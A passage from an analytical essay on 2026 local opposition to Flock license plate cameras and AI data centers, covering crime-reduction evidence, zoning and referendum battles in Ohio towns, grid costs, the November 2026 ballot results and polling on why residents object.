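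This problem affects Flock's best-known study. In 2024 the company announced that police solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States with the help of its technology, based on data from departments that use the cameras. One of the academics who had overseen the work later told the news site 404 Media that the departments' records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. Even if the 10% figure were exact, it wouldn't show how many of those crimes would have gone unsolved without Flock's technology.

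Before-and-after comparisons of a single place can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of everything else that changed there. This limits what can be concluded from an article that Flock's website carried in November 2026, *How One San Diego Neighborhood Broke a 10-Year Streak of Hate Crimes*, which covers one neighborhood over one period. Towns also tend to buy cameras after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whether or not they buy them.

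Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute, whose argument Laperruque cites, objects that crime fell across the country after the pandemic, in places with and without plate readers. For example, two similar hypothetical towns each have 1,000 car thefts a year. Thefts fall to 800 in the town that installs cameras and to 820 in the town that doesn't. The first town's police chief can truthfully announce a 20% drop since the cameras went up. But the comparison suggests that the cameras account for only 20 of the 200 fewer thefts, and even that assumes thefts would otherwise have fallen equally in both towns.

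Pye's objection refutes the claim that falling crime proves the cameras work, but the cameras may still reduce crime. A national decline could hide a modest extra fall in towns with cameras. Cameras could also affect nearby towns, since car thieves cross municipal lines. If arrests in a town with cameras keep thieves out of the town next door, comparing the two will understate the cameras' effect.

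A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems, and Cynthia Lum and colleagues published one in 2011. They randomly assigned half of 30 crime hot spots in two neighboring jurisdictions in northern Virginia to receive patrols by officers with plate readers mounted on their cars. The patrols had no detectable effect on crime in general or on vehicle crime in particular. The design was better than anything Flock has offered, but 15 hot spots in each group were too few to rule out a modest benefit. The experiment also tested only a few mobile readers in small areas, so it is weak evidence about whether a searchable network of 120,000 fixed cameras helps detectives after a crime.

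Whether plate readers help solve crimes is also a separate question from whether they prevent them. They could help police arrest more burglars without deterring others, and those arrests would still matter to the victims. The cameras quite likely help solve some cases, since there are too many examples for all of them to be coincidence, but there is very little evidence that they cause large drops in crime. A council could reasonably renew its contract for the arrests, but not because it expects crime to fall by a fifth.

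Better evidence wouldn't be hard to get. A state could help install cameras in the towns that want them, in random order, and compare clearance rates between towns that have them and towns still waiting. Flock has thousands of customers and could have organized such a trial years ago.

### Flock's changes of August 2026

On 13 August, eleven days after the Post's investigation appeared, Flock announced new policies. The main one cut the standard retention period to one week. The company also added guardrails on searches and safeguards for its AI tools during the year.

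Flock's seven-day retention period is only a default. The Record noted in October that Flock still allowed departments to keep data for 30 days in many cases. The ACLU, Stanley's organization, pointed to limits and exceptions throughout the new rules. Hawley's 10-day cap would be stricter than Flock's seven-day default because a department could lengthen the default if Flock let it, but couldn't exempt itself from a federal statute.

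Critics objected more to how the rules would be enforced. The new policies still rely on police departments to watch their own officers, which had failed in the cases that prompted the changes. An audit in Hall County, Georgia, shows how much work this oversight can take. The sheriff's office reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85, about one in nine, for a closer look. Some of those turned out to belong to homicide and stolen-car investigations. Even a careful reviewer can't always tell a bad search from a good one by reading the log, so someone has to check the flagged searches against the case files, and a department may run thousands of searches.

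Flock could do part of this itself, because it sees searches from every customer and would notice patterns a small department would miss. In December it promised a new product to prevent misuse, without saying how it would work. But the company earns its money from the police departments it would be reporting on, which is a good reason to give the job to someone independent.

The August changes don't seem to have slowed the cancellations much, since many cities left that month. But many of those votes may already have been scheduled, so it is too early to say the changes failed. They may have helped the campaign by confirming that something needed fixing. Or they may have kept hundreds of wavering cities from leaving, which would not show up in a tracker of canceled contracts.

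### What people want the cameras to do

Reason's *A new bill reflects the bipartisan backlash against Flock-enabled mass surveillance* (2026) cites surveys showing resistance in both parties. But support for plate readers depends heavily on the purpose a pollster names. It is high for tracking crime suspects and low for watching voters.

These answers are consistent, but they are hard to act on because the same camera serves both purposes. It photographs both the robber's car and the car outside the polling place, and how the photos are used depends on who searches them and why. A resident who wants one use without the other can't express that at a council meeting where the only choice is to renew or cancel. League City's ballot had the same problem. Some of the 54% who voted against the cameras would probably have accepted them with a warrant rule, and some of the 46% who voted for them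 may have wanted one too.

The polls also suggest a simpler explanation for the backlash than a change in how Americans feel about being watched. Many people may have always supported plate readers only for catching criminals. Someone with that view could have given a pollster the same two answers in 2023 and 2026, yet gone from ignoring the camera on her street to voting against it because she had since read what officers entered when they searched the system.

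## AI data centers: local costs, local permits and the 2026 votes

Opponents of a data center can often win by getting a council to do nothing, because a developer usually can't put a large industrial building on farmland until local officials change the rules for that land. Opponents of Flock, by contrast, have to persuade a city to give up something it already has.

### How a project reaches a town

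Developers look for a few hundred acres near high-voltage power lines and try to buy the land quietly, because owners would ask for more if they knew Amazon wanted it. Fortune (2026) describes a mother and daughter in Kentucky who turned down $26 million for the family farm. The daughter recalled pressure from developers who wouldn't identify themselves, and said she had worried that the company might use eminent domain to force a sale.

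Local officials often learn the buyer's identity before residents do and sign agreements not to disclose it. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* reports that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had such an agreement. The institute campaigns against these agreements, but its figure is consistent with what Gizmodo found elsewhere.

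The project becomes public when the developer asks for rezoning. A town's zoning map sets what owners may build on each parcel, which on farmland is typically houses and barns. To allow a data center, the council has to reclassify the land as industrial, and the city may also have to annex it if it lies outside the city limits. Ohio requires a public hearing before most zoning changes, with letters to nearby property owners at least 30 days ahead, according to the Cincinnati television station WCPO.

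Developers also ask for tax relief. A city can forgive property tax on the new buildings for decades, and a state can waive sales tax on the equipment. The sales tax waiver is worth a lot because data centers hold many servers, which their owners replace every few years. Texas's exemption is approaching a projected cost of $3.3 billion, according to Good Jobs First research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Ohio suspended its tax break in May 2026 after the cost far exceeded projections (Fortune, 2026).

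Finally, the data center needs a grid connection. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants can carry the load, and may have to build a substation or a transmission line first. This can take years, so developers often request power long before the council votes, and sometimes in several places at once. As a result, utilities have to plan for some data centers that are never built.

### Who pays for the grid

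American data centers used about 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024, and the central projection for 2030 is 11.8%, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited in Lorica (2026), *Water, Noise, Power*. Lorica thinks the most justified complaints about data centers are those about electricity.

A household's bill can rise even if a data center pays for every kilowatt-hour it uses. When a utility builds a power line or a power plant, it recovers the cost over decades, and regulators may let it spread that cost over all its customers. Data centers also compete for the existing electricity supply, which raises wholesale prices. If a data center closes early or never opens, the remaining customers may have to pay for the equipment built for it.

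But a large new customer can also lower bills, because it helps pay for wires and plants that the utility already owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the average price is 10 cents. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours:

- If serving it costs the utility an extra $100 million a year, the average price falls to about 9.2 cents.
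- If it costs an extra $400 million, because the utility has to build a new plant, the average price rises to about 11.7 cents.

Household bills would stay the same if the extra cost were $200 million, which is what the data center would pay at the old price. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $917 in the first case and $1,167 in the second, instead of $1,000. So whether data centers raise bills depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and whether regulators charge the extra cost to the data center.

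Evidence through 2024 mostly suggested that data centers were not raising other customers' electricity bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Their study covered all growth in demand and used statewide averages, so it can't rule out higher bills near particular data centers. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centers there were covering the cost of their electric service, but warned that the industry's growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

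Newer evidence is less favorable to data centers. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Virginia, pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that second year's $14.7 billion in payments to existing and forecast data centers. Utilities began passing the higher cost on to customers in mid-2025, after the Berkeley and Brattle data ends.

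The two findings are compatible because the grid had more spare capacity before 2025. The older finding shows that data centers don't have to raise bills, but it is a poor basis for promising an Ohio town in 2026 that they won't. Lorica notes that grid planners have since raised their ten-year forecast of growth in summer peak demand from 132 to 224 gigawatts in a single year. Much of the cheap spare capacity is now gone, though the monitor's estimate covers only PJM and other regions may have more.

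Regulators can protect households by making data centers pay the costs they cause. Ohio's utility commission ruled in 2025 that large new data centers served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This discourages speculative requests for power and leaves other customers with less of the bill if a project fails. But it doesn't stop data centers from raising the wholesale price of power that everyone pays.

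### Water, noise, land and jobs

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Many data centers remove this heat by evaporating water. Dry cooling uses less water but more electricity, so a developer who promises to use very little water may be planning to draw more power.

Data centers use a small amount of water nationally. Lorica cites direct use of about 66 billion liters in 2023, plus about 800 billion liters to generate their electricity. In Virginia, data centers accounted for less than 0.5% of water withdrawals. But the effect on local supplies can be much larger, and at six Virginia utilities the data centers' share ranged from almost nothing to about a fifth. Most of the state's data centers used no more water than a large office building, but one used 243 million gallons in a year, or about 666,000 gallons a day. A town needs to know how much water a proposed data center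 will use, and a confidentiality agreement can keep residents from finding out.

The noise comes from cooling fans and transformers that run day and night. Virginia identified a noise problem at roughly 15 sites, about 10% of those operating. Distance probably matters, since 29% of data center properties in the state were within 200 feet of land zoned for homes.

Most noise rules use A-weighting, a scale that can understate a low hum because it gives less weight to low-pitched sound, which human ears are less sensitive to. In one Virginia study that Lorica describes, researchers recorded a continuous low tone and estimated it at 39 decibels inside a typical house, but only 14 on the A-weighted scale, which is close to silence. A hum could therefore keep a resident awake and still measure well within the limit. However, the researchers didn't establish that the tone came from the data center,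 and evidence of long-term harm to health is very limited.

A data center campus can cover hundreds of acres of fields, and the land is unlikely to be farmed again. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, writes that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color, and traces much of the current movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility.

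In return, a town gets few permanent jobs. Amazon estimates that its proposed $4 billion data center in Wilmington, Ohio, would create at least 100 jobs with a payroll of $8 million, according to WYSO's *Federal judge* (2026). At 100 jobs, the average pay would be good, at $80,000, but each job would take $40 million of investment and almost five acres of land. Most of the money buys buildings and machines that take few people to run.

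### What supporters hope to gain

Supporters point to jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Tax revenue is probably their best argument. A data center is worth a great deal, but it adds no children to local schools and little traffic once it is built. Virginia's auditors found that data centers supplied as much as 31% of local revenue in one locality where the industry was well established.

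Tax relief can give away much of this revenue. Amazon wanted a 30-year property tax abatement for its data center in Wilmington. A town can still be better off with a partly abated data center than with a soybean field, and some companies make other payments in place of the taxes. Residents can't judge these deals without seeing the terms.

Some benefits don't appear in the tax figures. The owner of a Wilmington store open since 1909 told the council that he was tired of watching sales decline and thought rezoning could help. *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center* (Shakur, 2026) describes a water and sewer agreement that the city was considering in November. The agreement would require Amazon to build infrastructure that the city would then own, and it would reserve a large amount of water and sewer capacity for the company's campus.

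The computing is useful to people all over the world, but they don't have to live near the data center. A project could be good for the country and bad for the town, and the people who vote on the zoning live in the town.

### Why residents can say no

Because data centers need local approval, opponents have several chances to block them. They can persuade the council, sue over the way it voted, or collect signatures and ask the voters to overrule it.

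Lawsuits over procedure can stop even very large projects. Developers planned a 2,100-acre data center campus called the Digital Gateway beside a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia. Bloomberg's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026) recounts how courts voided the zoning approvals after a dispute over newspaper notices. One developer, Compass, abandoned its part of the plan. The last one, QTS, withdrew its appeal in July 2026, which ended the project, according to Tom's Hardware. Years of delay stopped the campus without the judges deciding whether it was a good idea.

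Ohio residents have also used the courts to get a data center referendum onto the ballot. The village of Ashville had made a tentative deal with EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas power plant, and its fiscal officer refused to forward a petition for a public vote. Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* reports that the state Supreme Court ordered the village to forward it. The ruling also limits councils' use of emergency declarations. An ordinary resolution takes effect after 30 days, which gives opponents time to organize, but a council can skip the wait by declaring an emergency. Councils must now explain why they can't wait, according to Sivaraman (2026), in *Ohio Supreme Court allows Ashville referendum against data center project*.

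Residents of Trenton, Ohio, submitted 336 signatures on a petition for a vote to limit data centers. The city council demanded 820, but the residents said the state constitution required only 128. A court found that the council had "disregarded applicable law" (Court News Ohio, *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*). Voters then approved a 25-megawatt limit on new data centers by 80% to 20% (Knobel, 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). According to Nissley (2026), *Trenton votes to ban data centers*, the result blocks the city from annexing 600 acres for Amazon and leaves the future of another data center, already under construction, in doubt.

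However, a city's power ends at its boundary. Before the vote, Halloran (2026) reported in *Trenton withdraws request to annex land for data center* that Amazon might instead go through the neighboring townships, one of which doesn't control its own zoning. The residents nearest the site could then have no local board able to refuse the project.

Liu (2026), in *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con*, argues that underfunded local governments are no match for the developers. This fairly describes the bargaining, in which a part-time council may face some of the richest companies in the world. But a council needs much less expertise to turn down a rezoning than to negotiate a good 30-year tax agreement, which may be one reason so many of these fights end in bans and delays rather than better terms.

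### Wilmington, from rezoning to referendum

Wilmington has just under 13,000 people and two separate data center proposals. Amazon wants to build on 471 acres in the southwest of the city. The November referendum was about a different 546-acre site nearby, which WHIO says was meant for Ardent Technologies.

Amazon's plan came first. In late November 2025, the council postponed a vote on the plan's tax abatement for the second time. On 4 December it advanced the measure five to one, with one abstention, as WYSU's *Wilmington residents will have to wait to learn fate* (2025) reported. The measure needed two more readings before a final vote.

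The second site came before the council in February 2026. County planners had advised the council to wait, citing unresolved questions about the Amazon project and its effects on the surrounding land. Residents packed the chamber. The council still voted five to two to rezone the four parcels from rural residential to light industrial, according to WCPO's *Wilmington city council approves zoning changes near proposed Amazon data center site*. One resident told the council that Amazon's project seemed to be "a done deal".

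The second site wasn't, because Ohio law let residents challenge the rezoning by petition. They needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the votes cast in the city in the last election for governor, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. About 45 volunteers collected 1,529 signatures in 25 days, an organizer told WCPO in *Wilmington voters to decide the fate of industrial rezoning for data centers*. That total equals almost half the city's votes in the election for governor.

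Homeowners trying to stop Amazon sued Wilmington for failing to notify the public properly, and on 14 July a federal judge ordered the city to redo its rezoning of Amazon's land and several other ordinances. The council unanimously rezoned the land again, this time passing the ordinances as emergency legislation. Rachel Brooks, a resident, sued, saying that the emergency label was meant to make a referendum harder, and a judge paused the rezoning for seven days, according to WCPO. If her challenge succeeds, Wilmington could vote on Amazon's site in 2027. In September the Ohio Supreme Court blocked a separate ballot measure to restrict data centers in the city, as Shakur reported.

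On 3 November, about 80% of Wilmington voters rejected each of the four rezonings. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) says the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart by then. The project may therefore have ended before the vote, but the result still means that any later developer would need a new council vote to use the land. Three weeks after the vote, the city was discussing water and sewer service for Amazon.

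The case shows how much depends on procedure. Both data center proposals needed rezoning by the same small city's council, but voters got to decide on only one of them, and the other is still moving forward.

### Blocked projects and moratoriums

The most widely quoted national count comes from Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs that tracks local opposition. It counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, which Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes as roughly equal to all of 2025. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). It also identified 843 opposition groups, in every state except Hawaii.

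These totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones, so a $5 billion campus delayed by three months can add as much as one the developer abandons. Someone also has to judge whether opposition caused a delay, since the project may have lacked power or financing too. A project in dispute from January to June might appear in both quarters' totals, so adding them could count it twice. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so the public can't easily check how it handles such cases.

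According to TechSpot, the disrupted projects made up more than half of the large developments that the group began tracking in the second quarter. The share among all new data centers may be lower, because a group that tracks opposition is more likely to notice a project when people are fighting it. The count is better evidence that disruption is common and expensive than of the odds that any one project will fail.

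Moratoriums are even harder to add up. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives examples rather than a national total, and they differ greatly:

| Place | Length of the halt | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Harpersville, Alabama | Six months | Developers had approached neighboring towns |
| Superior, Wisconsin | One year | Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line |
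| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months | Officials wanted time to write land-use and environmental rules |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Through 2031 | Limited local water supply |

Harpersville and Independence County had no specific proposal to stop. A town gives up little by passing a moratorium when no developer has asked to build there, and the moratorium may never affect a project. But it lets officials write the rules before they have a particular company's money to consider. At the state level, Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early in 2026, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has since launched a year-long halt on new hyperscale (warehouse-sized) data centers.

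### The votes of 3 November 2026

Alex Lundry, who built an online tracker of data center measures, counts 47 on local ballots that day, of which the side favoring restriction won 46. It took about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Bonatesta and most news reports give 40 of 41. The two counts agree on who won, and nearly all the disagreement is about which measures to include. Sorting Bonatesta's list into Lundry's categories, as closely as the descriptions allow, gives this comparison:

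| Type of measure | Bonatesta | Lundry | Average vote for restriction (Lundry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes | 9 | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project or site | 6 | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 5 | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums, all in Maine | 3 | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size limit or with exceptions | 12 | 14 | 71% |
| Rules about procedure | 5 | 5 | 51% |
| Financial guarantees | 1 | 1 | 87% |
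| Total | 41 | 47 | |

Four of the six extra measures are moratoriums in Maine, and the other two seem to be an advisory vote and a ban. Bonatesta's count for the whole year up to that day is also 46 of 47, because voters had favored limits in all six earlier contests. Ruddock reports votes in thirteen states, while Lundry and Trapnell count ten, perhaps because she includes places that voted earlier or will vote in December.

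Accounts of the size of the victory also differ. Across the 47 measures, 73% of all votes were against data centers. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters rejected them, but that figure is Lundry's median, the middle result when the measures are ranked. The average result was also about 73%, because a few weak results pulled it below the median. The 260,000 votes came from fewer than 260,000 people, since each Wilmington voter could cast four.

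Some of these votes were only advisory, so officials still make the decision. The advisory votes produced some of the biggest majorities, possibly because it is easy to vote no when the result isn't binding. Many of the "bans" also allow smaller data centers. Trenton's 25-megawatt limit would permit a building that serves local businesses, but not the campuses that companies build to train AI models.

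Lundry argues that the wording mattered. In the 38 measures that used the words "data center", the side for restriction averaged 76%, against 64% in the nine that didn't. But five of those nine were procedural measures that averaged 51%, so the other four must have averaged about 80%. Those four are probably the Wilmington rezonings, which asked about changing land from residential to industrial use. Voters there had been arguing about data centers for a year, so they didn't need the words on the ballot.

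The substance of each measure probably mattered more than its wording. A rule about procedure also applies to projects that residents may want, such as a factory, and it can restrict what they do with their own land. Grove City's measure requiring a public vote on large developments passed with only 55%. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents had to adopt zoning to get any say over a data center planned at an old power plant, and 53% of 627 voters supported it. A resident could oppose the data center and still vote against zoning.

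Harwood, North Dakota, was the only place where supporters of restrictions lost. The measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects, and about 75% of 430 voters rejected it. The industry can count this as a win, but those voters rejected an extra procedure and didn't say they wanted a data center. They also cast less than 0.2% of the votes in Lundry's count.

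Voters rejected all 13 measures that would have allowed or favored data centers and passed almost all the measures to restrict them. A simple habit of voting yes or voting no can't explain both results, and most voters evidently understood which side their vote supported.

Even so, the places that voted are not a random sample of American towns. Mahoney notes that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so they came from towns with enough organized opponents to collect signatures. SiouxFalls.Business' *Data center opponents fail* (2026) reports that opponents in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, submitted 5,012 of the 6,704 signatures they needed, and the city held no vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents got about 2,800 of the 5,000 they needed. Towns where residents welcome a data center, or don't care, have no reason to hold a referendum.

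The votes also leave out some towns where residents were angry. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that a tax incentive for a data center was not subject to a referendum, and Wilmington's residents lost their chance to vote on a broader restriction. Opposition clearly extends beyond the towns that voted, since 71% of Ohioans in a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites favored a temporary halt. But a town that would accept a pause might still approve a data center if the company paid its full taxes and power costs, and almost none of the November ballots offered voters that choice.

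## Competing explanations of the backlash

Polls by Embold Research for Heatmap, a climate news outlet, found American voters almost evenly split in August 2025 on living near a data center, with 43% in favor and 42% against. By the following spring, support had fallen to 21% and opposition had risen to 71%, Pluribus News reported. Embold surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message from 8 to 13 August 2026, and 75% said they would oppose a new data center near where they live, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Common Dreams reported that 61% were strongly opposed.

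Other pollsters got lower numbers, partly because of the answers they offered. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports 71% opposed in March 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports 49% for February and March, and 61% by the summer. Gallup offered two answers in favor and two against. Annenberg also let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter chose that answer in the summer survey. The two results are much closer for strong opposition, at 48% and 44%. So a little under half the public seems firmly against a local data center, and many others lean against one when they have to choose.

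In the Heatmap polls, 29 points of the 33-point rise in opposition came between August 2025 and the following spring. A feeling people have had for ten years, or an event in the summer of 2026, would not easily explain that timing.

### Anger at AI and the tech industry

Selinger and Ramjee call aggrieved populism the most common explanation for the backlash. They quote Nilay Patel, an editor at The Verge, who calls data center construction "a proxy for the public's feelings about AI", and Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, who considers data centers a symbol of people's frustration with AI. The writer Jacob Richards sees the resistance to Flock as part of a "larger anti-tech populism", and in Salon, Amanda Marcotte argues that activists who target the cameras are building momentum for a wider rebellion against the industry. Merchant notes that a grand jury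 refused to indict a man caught on camera destroying Flock equipment, which suggests that the anger isn't confined to activists.

Distrust of the industry has grown. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters consider Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019, while 47% say the reverse.

The survey that Selinger and Ramjee cite is weaker support than it appears. The share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it was 40% in 2023, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Americans were about as pessimistic about AI then, yet there was no comparable revolt against data centers. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. They are also the age group most opposed to local data centers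 in the Annenberg survey, at 70%. Populism may therefore explain the opposition among young people better than among older adults.

Two findings from the Annenberg surveys count against the idea that opposition to data centers is a proxy for feelings about AI. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in about four months, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same (42%, then 39%). And people who hadn't used AI in the past month were much more likely than the heaviest users to expect it to harm the country (54% vs. 29%), but only slightly more likely to oppose a local data center (64% vs. 60%).

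Long-standing distrust could still have contributed to the backlash without explaining its timing. Someone who had resented tech companies since 2019 might have had no opinion about data centers until one made the news, and then opposed it immediately. This fits the essay's view that populism is only part of the explanation.

Studies that compare data centers with other facilities disagree about why people oppose them. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, reports a randomized survey experiment that also covered warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of those facilities but use a data center proposal to pass judgment on the AI industry. Harvard's Salata Institute used a YouGov poll and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the poll, says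 people judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects, and that the expected effect on quality of life matters more than any other single factor. Both could be partly right if people who dislike the AI industry also expect its data centers to make their town worse.

### The buildings themselves

The blogger Andy Masley responded to the August Heatmap poll with a post titled *I think the data center backlash is mostly about data centers*. Masley argues that people oppose data centers because of what they believe data centers do to water, electricity and the places around them, and that commentators who look for a hidden motive tend to find one that matches their own politics.

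The argument that opposition to data centers is not a way to punish big tech rests largely on how people feel about the companies that build them. Only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. Even Facebook has a net approval of 13 points, compared with minus 60 for data centers. Amazon's warehouses would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to weaken the company, but they are among the most popular kinds of building in the country.

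This is good evidence against a simple wish for revenge, but it doesn't rule out populism. A person can like Amazon's deliveries and still think tech companies have too much power, as the Fox result suggests many do. Local people also get something from a warehouse, as Masley acknowledges, whereas the benefits of a data center go mostly to people elsewhere. In the polling Masley cites, an "AI data center" is less popular than a traditional one, which may reflect dislike of AI or the correct belief that the new buildings are much larger.

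Masley also relies on the reasons opponents give. In April 2026, Gallup asked opponents to explain their position in their own words. Half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, a similar share mentioned costs, and 16% mentioned pollution. Between 14% and 27% mentioned AI, depending on how far Gallup's two AI categories overlap.

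People cite AI much more often when a pollster lists it as an option. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports a May survey in which 1,000 adults checked off what they would consider if a company proposed a data center nearby. Of these, 44% chose job losses from AI or automation and 37% chose AI changing society for the worse, but more (59%) chose higher energy or water prices. Open questions show what comes to mind first, while checklists also pick up concerns that people share but hadn't thought of. AI is probably a real but secondary reason for many people's opposition, so Masley is right about the main reason but too quick to minimize AI.

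Masley himself attributes the backlash to several years of negative news coverage, some of it wrong. One widely repeated claim was that data centers had raised electricity bills by 267%. According to Masley, the figure referred to a wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a recently closed nuclear plant in New York. Masley admits that blaming mistaken beliefs is convenient for someone who has long argued that the environmental worries are exaggerated. Mistaken beliefs also can't fully explain the backlash, since some local complaints about noise, tax breaks and secrecy are accurate.

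### Electricity bills

Lundry interprets the November 2026 elections as a vote about affordability, in which data centers were the part of the problem that voters could see. A town can vote on a building that residents expect to raise their power bills, but not on grocery prices. In an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters, the most common main worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, at 23%. Harms from AI and strain on the grid came next with 15% each, and 13% chose water. Texans mostly expect to pay more too: 76% of the state's voters told University of Houston pollsters that their own bill would go up if a data center opened nearby.

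Electricity comes up in almost every survey. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) also found that its use was the biggest concern. The sociologist Dana Fisher told Spotlight PA (2026) that the war with Iran had raised energy prices and made people very aware of anything else that might raise them. She thinks the argument about energy prices works well across ideological lines. The timing fits too, because utilities in PJM's region began passing on higher capacity costs in mid-2025, shortly before opposition took off.

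But people who worry about energy costs aren't much more opposed than people who don't. In Gallup's March survey, 73% of those worried about the availability and affordability of energy opposed a local data center, as did 65% of those who weren't. The gap was much larger for worry about the environment, with 78% of the worried opposed and 52% of the rest. Energy bills may have mattered more by November.

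Utility bills alone also don't easily explain how much money people want. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000. Virginia's auditors had estimated that data centers could add at most $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. At that rate, $10,000 would cover the increase for more than 22 years. People tend to name high prices when they don't expect anyone to pay, so the figure shouldn't be taken literally. But the 22% who wanted more than a million dollars evidently objected for reasons other than their utility bills.

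Lundry also shows how easily a survey can exaggerate the importance of an issue. In the OpenAI-funded survey, the pollsters asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. The same caution applies to *Data Center National Polling* (2026), published by the AI policy group ARI. In its July survey, 77% of voters were concerned about higher bills, 77% about deals made without public input, and at least 73% about every other item on the list. Because large majorities were concerned about every item, these results don't show which one matters most to voters.

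### A story without a party

Caulfield (2026), in *Note on Masley's "I think the data center backlash"*, mostly agrees with Masley but asks why people heard so much about data centers in the first place. One reason Caulfield gives is that any reporter can turn the subject into a local story, such as a developer buying out a farm, building in a poor neighborhood, or taking land that the town wanted for a factory. Different audiences can find their own grievance in the subject, which helps opponents recruit people who would normally have nothing to do with each other.

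Caulfield also argues that people heard dozens of negative stories about data centers before their political leaders told them what to think. By contrast, most Americans already know which side they are supposed to take on a coal plant or a wind farm, so bad news about either one changes few minds. Caulfield suspects that reporters, researchers and professors find stories about AI especially interesting because it has disrupted their work more than most people's.

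If Caulfield is right about the parties, opposition should have started out similar on both sides and then diverged as politicians chose positions. In most polls, majorities of both parties oppose local data centers, but Democrats do so by considerably more. Annenberg found 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed, and a CBS exit poll that Lundry cites found 87% and 62%. In a July poll covered by the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home. Opposition had also grown faster among Democrats, as one would expect if party loyalties were beginning to matter.

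Political leaders did speak out during the big swing, however. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers from a period ending in January 2026. Among posts opposing data centers, those about Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on construction drew the most engagement. A call from Sanders would normally push many Republicans to take the other side. It may not have done so because prominent people on the right, including Steve Bannon, were attacking AI too. Caulfield's point may therefore be better described as mixed signals than missing ones. Republicans could oppose data centers and still agree with prominent people on the right, even if their president supported building them.

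### Living near one

According to Weinstein, data centers are a symbol to people of any political background because they are visible. If seeing the buildings turns people against them, those who live nearby should object most.

*Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that living near a data center has little effect on people's views. Pew also calculated that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center. Yet in a May 2026 survey by Milltown Partners, a communications firm, only 23% of respondents thought there might be one near their home, and just 8% knew for certain. Some people wouldn't call five miles "near", but many Americans must have a data center in the area without knowing it. Like the license plate cameras, the buildings can stand in plain sight for years without bothering anyone.

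Weinstein's explanation works better if opposition depends on people being able to picture a data center. A photograph of a windowless complex beside a farmhouse can make an impression on someone who has never driven past one. Location may matter more in the future. According to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, but two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas, where they are harder to miss.

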